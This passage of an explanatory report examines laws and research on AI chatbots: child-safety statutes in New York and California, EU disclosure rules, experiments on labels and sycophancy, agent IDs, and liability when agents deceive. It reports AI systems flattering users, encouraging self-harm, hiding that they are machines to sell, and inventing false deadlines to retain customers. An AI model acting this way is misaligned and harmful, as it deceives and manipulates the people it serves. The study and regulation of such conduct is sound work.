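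A capability test is very strict when applied to a language model. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million conversations with teenagers a year and encourages self-harm in one of every million. The company can then foresee about 20 cases a year. Read literally, Connecticut's test would bar the company from offering the chatbot to minors there, however good its safeguards were. Under a "reasonable measures" test, the question would instead be whether the company could have prevented more of those cases. A court might soften Connecticut's test by judging the chatbot with its safeguards switched on and ignoring very rare failures, but that reading is not obvious from the phrase "capable of".

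The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have applied a similar test, keeping companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad but promised to develop another the following year, according to the California State Assembly.

### New York's twelve barred features

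Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that an operator may not provide to anyone it knows to be under 18:

1. Suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, or feels human emotions, including when it plays a fictional character.
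2. Stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Presenting output as its own opinion or making emotional appeals, even at the user's request.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Raising the user's emotions beyond what a direct reply requires.
6. Using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
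7. Deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings.
8. Any other design that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it in regulations.
9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encouraging users to keep the conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid help from professionals and suitable adults.
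11. Optimising engagement at the expense of its safety guardrails.
12. Producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Few people would object to banning chatbots from encouraging suicide or producing sexual content for children. The rules on opinions, characters and flattery are more contentious because they affect ordinary conversation. A history chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a class of 12-year-olds would apparently break the law, even if every child knows it is software. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

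The limit on memory could even make chatbots less safe. For example, a 15-year-old might tell a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating, then ask it on Wednesday for a low-calorie meal plan. A safe response would take Monday's conversation into account, but the law has no exception that clearly allows this. California's law avoids the problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its memory limits.

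Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order refunds, damages, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify whether a violation is one message, one conversation or one user. If each message counts as a violation, 1,000 flattering replies could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

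### California's risk assessments and audits

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it had fairly broad support, including from OpenAI. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), relies more on procedure than New York's law does.

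From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other evaluations. This is sensible because benchmarks usually measure what a chatbot writes rather than how it affects a child.

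Operators that admit children must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. These include claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The list covers flattery only if it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context".

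By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if doing so would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

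Independent audits begin by 2029 and recur every two years, with an extra audit if a substantial modification increases the risk to children. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, although some companion apps with many young users may earn far less than that. The operator must send a summary of each audit to the attorney general and publish a shorter one, but the full report stays confidential, even if the attorney general obtains a copy. Outside researchers will therefore find it hard to compare chatbots.

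Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

### The cancellation example

Dana's case falls mostly outside these rules. She is an adult, so the bans on simulated emotion in New York and California do not protect her. She was also dealing with a customer-service agent, and China's Measures and most of the state laws exclude those. S9051B exempts customer-service chatbots only if they cannot respond on other topics, and the line about missing their talks suggests that this agent could. If Dana were 17 and the service knew it, that line might be unlawful in New York because it suggests that the agent has feelings. The false claim about her records would still not be unlawful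 there, because none of the twelve features covers a false statement about a company's data policy.

### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy in a chatbot usually means agreeing with users or praising them to please them. Researchers commonly measure it by changing what a model is told about the user while keeping everything else the same. For example, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on a text, varying whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The feedback tended to follow the user's opinion. In another test, they challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?" and counted how often the assistant backed down.

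A similar method could produce evidence for a court. Suppose a chatbot gives an essay 62 out of 100 when a student says a stranger wrote it, and 80 when she says it is her own. Part of that 18-point difference may be ordinary kindness, so investigators also ask teachers to mark essays with and without the author present. If the teachers add 8 points when the author is there, the chatbot's excess is 10 points.

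This fits California's wording quite well, because the teachers provide the context for judging whether praise is disproportionate. It also fits the duty to take reasonable measures, since an operator could show that a change in training cut the excess from 10 points to 3. Someone would still have to decide how large an excess is acceptable, and the answer might differ between a nervous 9-year-old and a student applying to university.

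The method is less useful in New York, where the law bans flattery, not just excessive flattery. An average over hundreds of essays cannot show whether a particular compliment was unlawful. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would be illegal and finds no direct answer in the text. It also notes that an earlier draft banned flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by issuing regulations that define flattery by comparison with what a good teacher would say. Until then, it is safest for operators to remove all praise, even earned praise, from conversations with minors.

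Sycophancy is harder to measure when a question has no correct answer. If a teenager describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot takes her side, people may disagree about whether it was flattering her or was right. Raters in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues had low agreement on hard cases, which suggests that courts would hear conflicting expert evidence.

### Free speech

A law against chatbot flattery or opinions regulates what chatbots can say, and US courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A chatbot company could make the same argument against New York's rules on opinions and fictional characters.

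States can reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies. But the judge also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, which leaves a strong version of the objection open. States can also reply that they are regulating a product's design. This argument works for a two-hour daily limit, which applies whatever the chatbot says, but hardly for a ban on flattery, because an inspector would have to read the chatbot's words to detect it.

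The risk assessments required by SB 1119, California's more procedural law, will probably be challenged in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier state law that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because this forced them to give opinions about speech. SB 1119 might survive a similar challenge because its assessments cover harm from using a chatbot, not only harmful content. Both new laws allow the remaining provisions to stand if a court strikes one down, so New York could lose its ban on flattery and keep its ban on encouraging suicide.

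### Age checks and general-purpose assistants

Laws that protect only children still affect adults, because companies have to tell the two apart. New York defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. But the operator may provide features barred for minors to an adult only after using an approved method to establish that she is not a minor, and her word alone is not enough. If an age-estimation tool misclassifies 5% of adults as minors, 50,000 of every million adult users would have to prove their age or use the restricted version.

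To limit the intrusion, the law requires operators to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that does not need government identification or that lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These safeguards partly address the privacy objection, but the checks remain a burden. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, but that ruling concerned material that states may keep from children, so it gives less support to checking adults' ages before a chatbot can compliment them.

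California lets operators either determine each user's age, normally from a signal sent by the app store or operating system, or apply the main protections for children to everyone. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups complained that an earlier version of the bill placed duties on operators for all "users" without making clear whether this included adults. The final law largely addresses this complaint by applying most of its protections to "child users", but operators that do not check ages will still restrict their adult customers.

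The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected more broadly in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that an earlier draft would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of a companion chatbot, and that students who cannot afford a private tutor would lose most. Legislators removed some of the provisions it criticised, including a right for individuals to sue and a ban on words such as "I" and "me". But the enacted definition still covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation.

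Supporters respond that the danger justifies the bill's breadth. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the State Assembly, told Bloomberg Government in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that lawmakers have to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. That is a good reason to include general assistants and to set strict rules on self-harm, but a much weaker reason to forbid a coding assistant from telling a 16-year-old which programming language it would recommend. A better law would apply the rules on dangerous content to every chatbot, and the rules on opinions and relationships only where the chatbot invites an emotional bond.

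Companies may avoid the problem by excluding children altogether. California's law imposes far fewer duties on an operator that bars under-18s and publishes how it checks ages. Some children would then lose a useful tool, while others would claim to be adults and receive none of the protections.

### Federal pressure on the states

A company that operates nationwide has to follow many different rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department by executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

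An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can pre-empt one by passing a statute that overrides it. Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. The 2025 order asked officials to propose overriding state AI rules, but it exempted child-safety laws. The chatbot laws are therefore safer from federal pressure than most state AI rules, particularly where they protect only minors. A court might still be asked to decide whether a rule on flattery counts as a child-safety law.

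Both states drafted their laws with such challenges in mind. SB 1119 does not require operators to do anything that violates federal law, and S9051B does not apply when the user is physically outside New York. That exception makes it harder to argue that New York is regulating the rest of the country, though a company may decide that running a separate version for New York isn't worth the trouble.

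### Whether the rules reduce harm

It is too early to know whether these rules protect anyone. Nine of the twelve state laws have not yet taken effect, nor have S9051B or the main duties in SB 1119. China's Measures have been in force for less than five months, and New York's first companion law has applied only since November 2025. The Business Council objected to an earlier version of S9051B on the grounds that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce that first law, so legislators were adding to it without knowing its effects.

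Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to show quickly whether a law works. Suppose chatbots contribute to serious self-harm in 1 of every 100,000 teenage users each year, and a state has 500,000 such users. The state would have five cases a year on average. Even if a law halved the risk, the fall to two or three cases would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Researchers could get an earlier answer by studying what chatbots do. They could set up test accounts with a listed age of 15 in New York and in a state without similar rules, and compare how often each chatbot flatters the user, claims to have feelings or resists a goodbye before and after 1 January 2027. Because state laws start on different dates, they could repeat the comparison several times. A fall in these behaviours would show that companies were complying, but it would not prove that children were better off. To find that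 out, researchers would also need to follow children, including those who moved to apps that ignore the law.

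## Telling people they are dealing with a machine

Some of the companion laws require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required almost any AI system that converses with people to tell them it is a machine. This duty is easy to meet, and enforcing it doesn't require deciding what counts as manipulation. But a notice corrects only the false belief that the user is talking to a person. A customer who already knows she is talking to a machine is no better able to spot a false price or a hidden sales target because of it. In the cancellation example, disclosure would have made a difference only if Dana had thought the agent was a person, and even then the claim about her records would still have been false.

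### California's bot laws

California has had a disclosure law since 1 July 2019 (National Law Review, *When AI Feels Human*, 2026). The law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale, among other purposes (summarized in CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). An enforcer therefore has to show the bot operator's purpose as well as what the customer believed. Legislators tried to amend the law in 2025, but the bill stalled in committee that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

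A new Californian law, AB 1609, is simpler but covers fewer companies. According to *California legislation end of session check in*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, let them ask for a human agent during business hours, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. Governor Newsom signed the law on 28 September 2026, and bills signed in 2026 generally take effect on 1 January 2027 (CalChamber, 2026). The right to reach a person may be more valuable than the notice, because it lets customers act on what they have been told.

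### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them in detail. Like the Commission's guidance on Article 5, these guidelines do not bind the courts.

| Provision | Who must act | What people should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | The provider of a system that interacts directly with people | That they are dealing with an AI system |
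| Article 50(2) | The provider of a system that generates or alters text, images, audio or video | That the content is artificial, through a machine-readable mark and a way to detect it |
| Article 50(3) | The deployer of a system that infers emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data | That the system is operating |
| Article 50(4) | The deployer of a system that produces deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest for which no human editor takes responsibility | That AI generated or altered the content |

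Article 50(1) matters most for conversational agents. The provider must build the notice into the system, and each person must receive it by the start of the first interaction. A banner, a greeting or a spoken sentence at the beginning of a call can be enough. The Commission considers several methods insufficient on their own, including a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, a general statement that a website uses AI, and calling the system an "assistant".

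One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as companion apps, health or financial advice, complaints handling, and conversations with children or people in distress. A system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks or seems confused.

A rule that requires agents to say they are machines when asked is unusually easy to test. An inspector can open 200 chats, ask in each one whether there is a person on the other end, and count the wrong answers. Agents that make calls or send emails are harder to inspect, because the inspector has to wait to be contacted or rely on the provider's records.

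A business that builds its own agent is a provider and has to comply with Article 50(1). A shop that buys a finished agent is normally only a deployer, so it may fall outside the rule even if it gives the agent a human name and hides the notice, unless its changes make it the provider of a new system. Consumer law is the better tool against such a shop, since presenting a machine as a member of staff could be a misleading practice.

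The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the rules on which figure applies are the same as for Article 5. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland's office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up.

### When no notice is necessary

Article 50(1) does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to an average member of the system's audience, a standard borrowed from consumer law. The European Commission would allow this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but not a helpdesk chatbot or a robot pet that looks and behaves like a real animal. It is not enough that most people have heard of chatbots,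 because they may still fail to recognise one.

Another exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover a chatbot that the public can use to report crimes.

A company also has no duty under Article 50(1) if its staff use AI to draft replies, then review them properly and send them. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review does not count, but it is hard to say how much review is enough. An employee who approves 300 messages an hour has 12 seconds for each. Customers would reasonably think they were corresponding with a person, even though that person was doing little more than approving the AI's drafts.

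### Agents that contact other people

Disclosure becomes more complicated when an agent contacts someone who never chose to use it. Suppose a tenant asks her agent to negotiate the rent, and it emails her landlord. Under the guidelines, the agent must tell the landlord that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider does not know in advance whom the agent will meet, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. Agents that only exchange data with each other have no such duty.

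Naming the tenant is useful because it tells the landlord who will be bound by a promise. But the article requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases the rest on the need for accountability, so a company could argue in court that the rest goes beyond the article's text. Naming the user can also expose private information. Someone who has an agent ask a clinic about HIV tests may not want the agent to give her name.

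### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the content their systems generate, for example with a watermark hidden in an image or with metadata that records the image's origin. They must also make available a detection tool whose results people can understand. The European Commission expects the marks to survive common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible. Summaries need a mark, but corrected grammar, translations, source code and a model's chain of thought do not.

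Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking content, but the extra time did not apply to the notice in Article 50(1). As 凤凰网 pointed out on the day the deadline passed, the EU was still drafting common technical standards, so companies remain unsure which methods will satisfy the authorities in some situations.

A mark does little for a person in the middle of a conversation, because she can't see it unless she or her software runs the detector. A missing mark is also weak evidence that a human made something, since the content may predate the rule, or someone may have made it with an open model and left the mark out. Marks are more useful to platforms that check large amounts of content automatically, but the Act does not require platforms that only distribute content to preserve them.

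### Whether labels reduce persuasion

The case for labels assumes that people will be more careful once they know AI wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

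The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not ignored it. But older participants reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

Without a disclosure law, most AI text would carry no label, so the law should be judged by comparing labelled AI text with unlabelled AI text. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that adding a label changes how persuasive the text is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found mixed results. In one experiment, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human, especially a human expert, but that comparison doesn't show the effect of adding a label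 to unlabelled text.

Article 50(1) covers live conversations, which differ from written messages. In the week before it took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a model that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The researchers chose policies on which AI had been persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. This version also included the position the chatbot would defend, quotes from its instructions and the fact that it would try to hide its goal.

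Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the warning about the chatbot's purpose. The researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

This is probably because the label told people what they already knew. Even in the group without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. That is a weak reason to widen the exception for obvious cases. A banner costs almost nothing, and if 1% of a company's 10 million customers mistook its chatbot for a person, that would be 100,000 people.

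The warning about purpose worked better because it gave people new information. It reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies and made participants less willing to accept the campaign's methods. A commercial version might read, "This agent has instructions to talk you out of cancelling." Businesses would have an incentive to describe their aims as vaguely as possible, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They caution that the effect could fade as people get used to the warnings, and their experiment cannot show which part of the warning mattered.

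Warnings do not always work, even when they tell people more than that a chatbot is AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, slightly lowered their trust in it but did not reliably make them less convinced they had been right or more willing to make amends.

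Of the two stronger warnings, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's told people exactly which view the chatbot was promoting, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' described a general tendency that users could assume affected only other people. Flattery may also be harder to resist than a political argument because it concerns users' opinions of themselves. The experiments used different models and measured different things, so either explanation could be right. A regulator should test the exact wording of a warning before requiring it.

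### When a label changes behaviour

Field experiments on phone calls have found much larger effects. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a company used either chatbots or human workers to make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied automated calls to 11,000 Chinese truck drivers about freight jobs and found that disclosure reduced their response rate by about 11%.

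These results are compatible with the survey experiments. Someone who answers the phone may well assume a person is calling, so the disclosure tells her something new, and she can hang up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, required people to complete at least two rounds of chat, and acknowledge that they could not measure whether a label would have stopped anyone from starting. Disclosure therefore seems most useful for calls and unexpected messages, and least useful in a chat window that everyone recognises as automated. The size of the effect today is uncertain, because the sales experiment is seven years old and people have become much more familiar with AI.

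The sales result also shows why some companies will be tempted to hide that the caller is a machine. If a voice agent makes 50 sales in every 1,000 calls and disclosure cuts that by 80%, the company makes only 10.

Labels can also make people distrust honest speakers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research on news, including a study in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate whether or not they were true. A label with this effect does not help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

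### Repeated reminders

New York's first companion law requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, but nobody has good evidence that reminders help people who use a companion for months. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Laestadius, a researcher at the university, and a colleague argue that constant reminders could make isolated people more distressed. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she has nobody else may take the reminder as proof that she is alone. In The Independent, Laestadius calls for research into when chatbots should send reminders and when they should pause them.

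This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental finding. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested stayed on screen throughout the chat, but each participant had only one short conversation. A companion app company could provide better evidence by randomly assigning adult users to different reminder schedules and tracking their loneliness and hours of use for several months.

### Identifiers that lead to a deployer

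A notice does not tell people who is responsible for the machine, and they have to rely on the agent for any further details. An identifier would give them something to check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, just as an aircraft's registration identifies one particular Boeing 747. Chan considers IDs most justified where a system makes payments or contacts real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes how an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. The deployer would attach the identifier to the agent's output, perhaps with an "agent card" containing further details.

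Suppose a travel company's agent emails a hotel to change a booking. The email carries an ID, and the hotel's software checks with the travel company's system that the agent exists. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent has a global identifier and its home domain confirms that it is genuine. The hotel then knows which company to contact if something goes wrong. A bank could make the same check before accepting a payment, though the check wouldn't show either business whether what the agent said was true.

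In its guidelines, the European Commission encourages agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. It also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store proof of who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

A fraudster can defeat the system by leaving the ID off. As long as most honest agents have no ID, a missing one is not suspicious, so the check becomes useful only when hotels, banks and platforms start refusing agents without one. Even then, a fraudster could get an ID through a shell company or steal one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), another paper by Chan and co-authors, acknowledges the risk of theft and warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

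IDs also threaten privacy. If a consumer's shopping agent always shows the same ID, shops can recognise it and combine their records of what she buys. Issuing a new ID for each transaction would reduce this risk. The deployer could keep the list linking IDs to users, and reveal an entry only when an authority had good reason to ask.

### Credentials that prove someone is human

An agent that pretends to be a person will not present an agent ID. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) instead propose giving people a way to prove that they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design these credentials, describes three parties: a user, an issuer and the online service that requests proof.

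The issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person, and may also check that she has not already received a credential. One existing method scans her iris. When a dating site later asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site can then confirm that a person is behind the account without learning her name.

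The proof does not show that she is typing the messages, because she could give her credential to an AI agent or rent it to a fraudster. Requiring the proof would still make large-scale deception more expensive. If credentials rent for $20 each and every account needs its own, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $200,000. That might ruin a scheme that earns a few dollars per account, but it would hardly deter someone who needs only one convincing account to steal a person's savings.

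The privacy of the scheme depends heavily on the issuer. If the issuer keeps iris scans and they leak, people cannot change their eyes as they would a password. A badly designed credential could also let websites and the issuer work out together who visited which site. Some people will refuse the scan or be unable to complete it, and they will have less choice as more websites demand a credential. A website that admitted only humans would also turn away the shopping agents that many consumers now use, so it would have to accept agent IDs as well.

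## Liability and loyalty when an agent deceives

An agent ID may lead a deceived customer to the right company, but she still needs legal grounds for making it pay. Private law, which people enforce by suing each other, has dealt with lies for centuries, but it usually assumes that a person told the lie or ordered it. When an agent invents a deadline, the deployer may not know about it, the developer has never dealt with the customer, and the software has no money to pay her. The legal theories that best fit this situation mostly do not depend on whether anyone meant to deceive.

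### Why fraud fits badly

To win a fraud case in most common-law countries, a customer must prove that the defendant made a false statement, meant her to rely on it, and caused her a loss when she did. She must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. This last requirement comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889), in which the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power because they honestly expected the government to approve it. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud.

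A company is normally liable for a fraud that an employee commits at work, but an AI agent is not an employee. As Kolt notes, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A court would therefore look for knowledge or intent among the people behind the agent. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate, when it asked what the programmer knew. That approach makes sense when a person wrote the rule the program followed, but a language model can compose a sentence for a customer that no person wrote. Using a lie detector on the model would not solve this problem, because a high score does not show what anyone at the company knew.

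A customer might still prove recklessness. Suppose a service receives 40 complaints in March about a false deadline, and its managers leave the agent running. A customer deceived in April or later could argue that the managers did not care whether the agent's statements were true. But this rule gives companies a reason not to read their complaints, and it doesn't help customers deceived earlier.

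*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Treating an agent's conduct as intentional could make fraud claims possible again, but a customer would need evidence of how the agent behaved across many conversations, and the company holds most of that evidence.

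Some scholars would instead make the agent a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but they act through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An agent may have no such officeholder. Making it a legal person could even leave customers worse off, if a company could blame an agent that owned nothing.

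### The Air Canada chatbot

Negligent misrepresentation fits better because it requires carelessness rather than a guilty mind. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case about a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount.

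The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found that Moffatt had proved every element of negligent misrepresentation.

| What the customer must prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | An airline owes one to its customers |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own policy page contradicted it |
| The company was negligent | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
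| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt overpaid by C$650.88 |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

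The case is less important as a precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley wrote on a mailing list that it analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, the tribunal did not have to decide how much care a company must take with a language model that writes a new answer each time. A better-prepared company would bring test results and argue that it had done all it reasonably could.

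American courts are also more cautious about claims based on careless statements that cause only financial loss. Many states require a special relationship between the speaker and the listener, or limit these claims to information supplied for business transactions. A consumer who relied on a shop's chatbot might not qualify.

### Judging AI conduct by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, generalise the idea behind cases like Moffatt's. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intention might let companies avoid liability by using them. They propose judging AI conduct by objective standards. A court could presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ask whether the people who design, deploy and use it took reasonable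 care. A company that replaces a human agent with an AI one should owe its customers no less care.

One traditional test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In symbols, this condition is *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

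Suppose a service handles 100,000 cancellation chats a year. Its agent invents a deadline in 2% of them, and one in four of those customers stays because of it and loses $180. The probability of harm in each chat is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%, so the expected loss is 90 cents per chat, or $90,000 a year. If the service could prevent nearly all of this loss with $20,000 software that checks the agent's statements against company policy, it would be negligent not to buy it.

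A service with 5,000 such chats would cause an expected loss of $4,500, so it would not have to buy the same software. It might still be negligent for not using a fixed cancellation message, which would cost almost nothing.

The harm must also be foreseeable, which Kolt thinks may be the wrong requirement for agents that behave unpredictably. This objection is weaker for deception in sales, because a company can easily foresee that an agent with a target for retaining customers will sometimes say false things to meet it, even if the company can't predict the exact words.

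### Kolt's principal-agent problem

Kolt approaches liability through the principal-agent problem, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A principal gives another person, the agent, work to do on her behalf. The agent may not do what she wants, and she can't control everything he does without losing the benefit of delegating.

The problem has three main parts: the agent usually has information that the principal lacks, it needs discretion because no instruction covers every situation, and it may be disloyal. Human agents must disclose important facts they know, but it is an open scientific question what an AI agent "knows". Disloyal human agents usually act out of self-interest. There is only limited evidence that AI agents have self-interest, but the companies that build them have commercial interests, so an AI agent may still fail to serve its user.

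Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents.

| Remedy | How it works on people | Why it may fail on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Bonuses and penalties make the agent want what the principal wants | Software does not value money by default, and often lacks competence rather than motivation |
| Monitoring | The principal supervises the agent and reviews the work | AI agents may act too fast, too often and too strangely for people to follow |
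| Enforcement | The agent fears dismissal, damages, prison or disgrace | Fines and disgrace do not deter software, and shutting it down may be costly or difficult |

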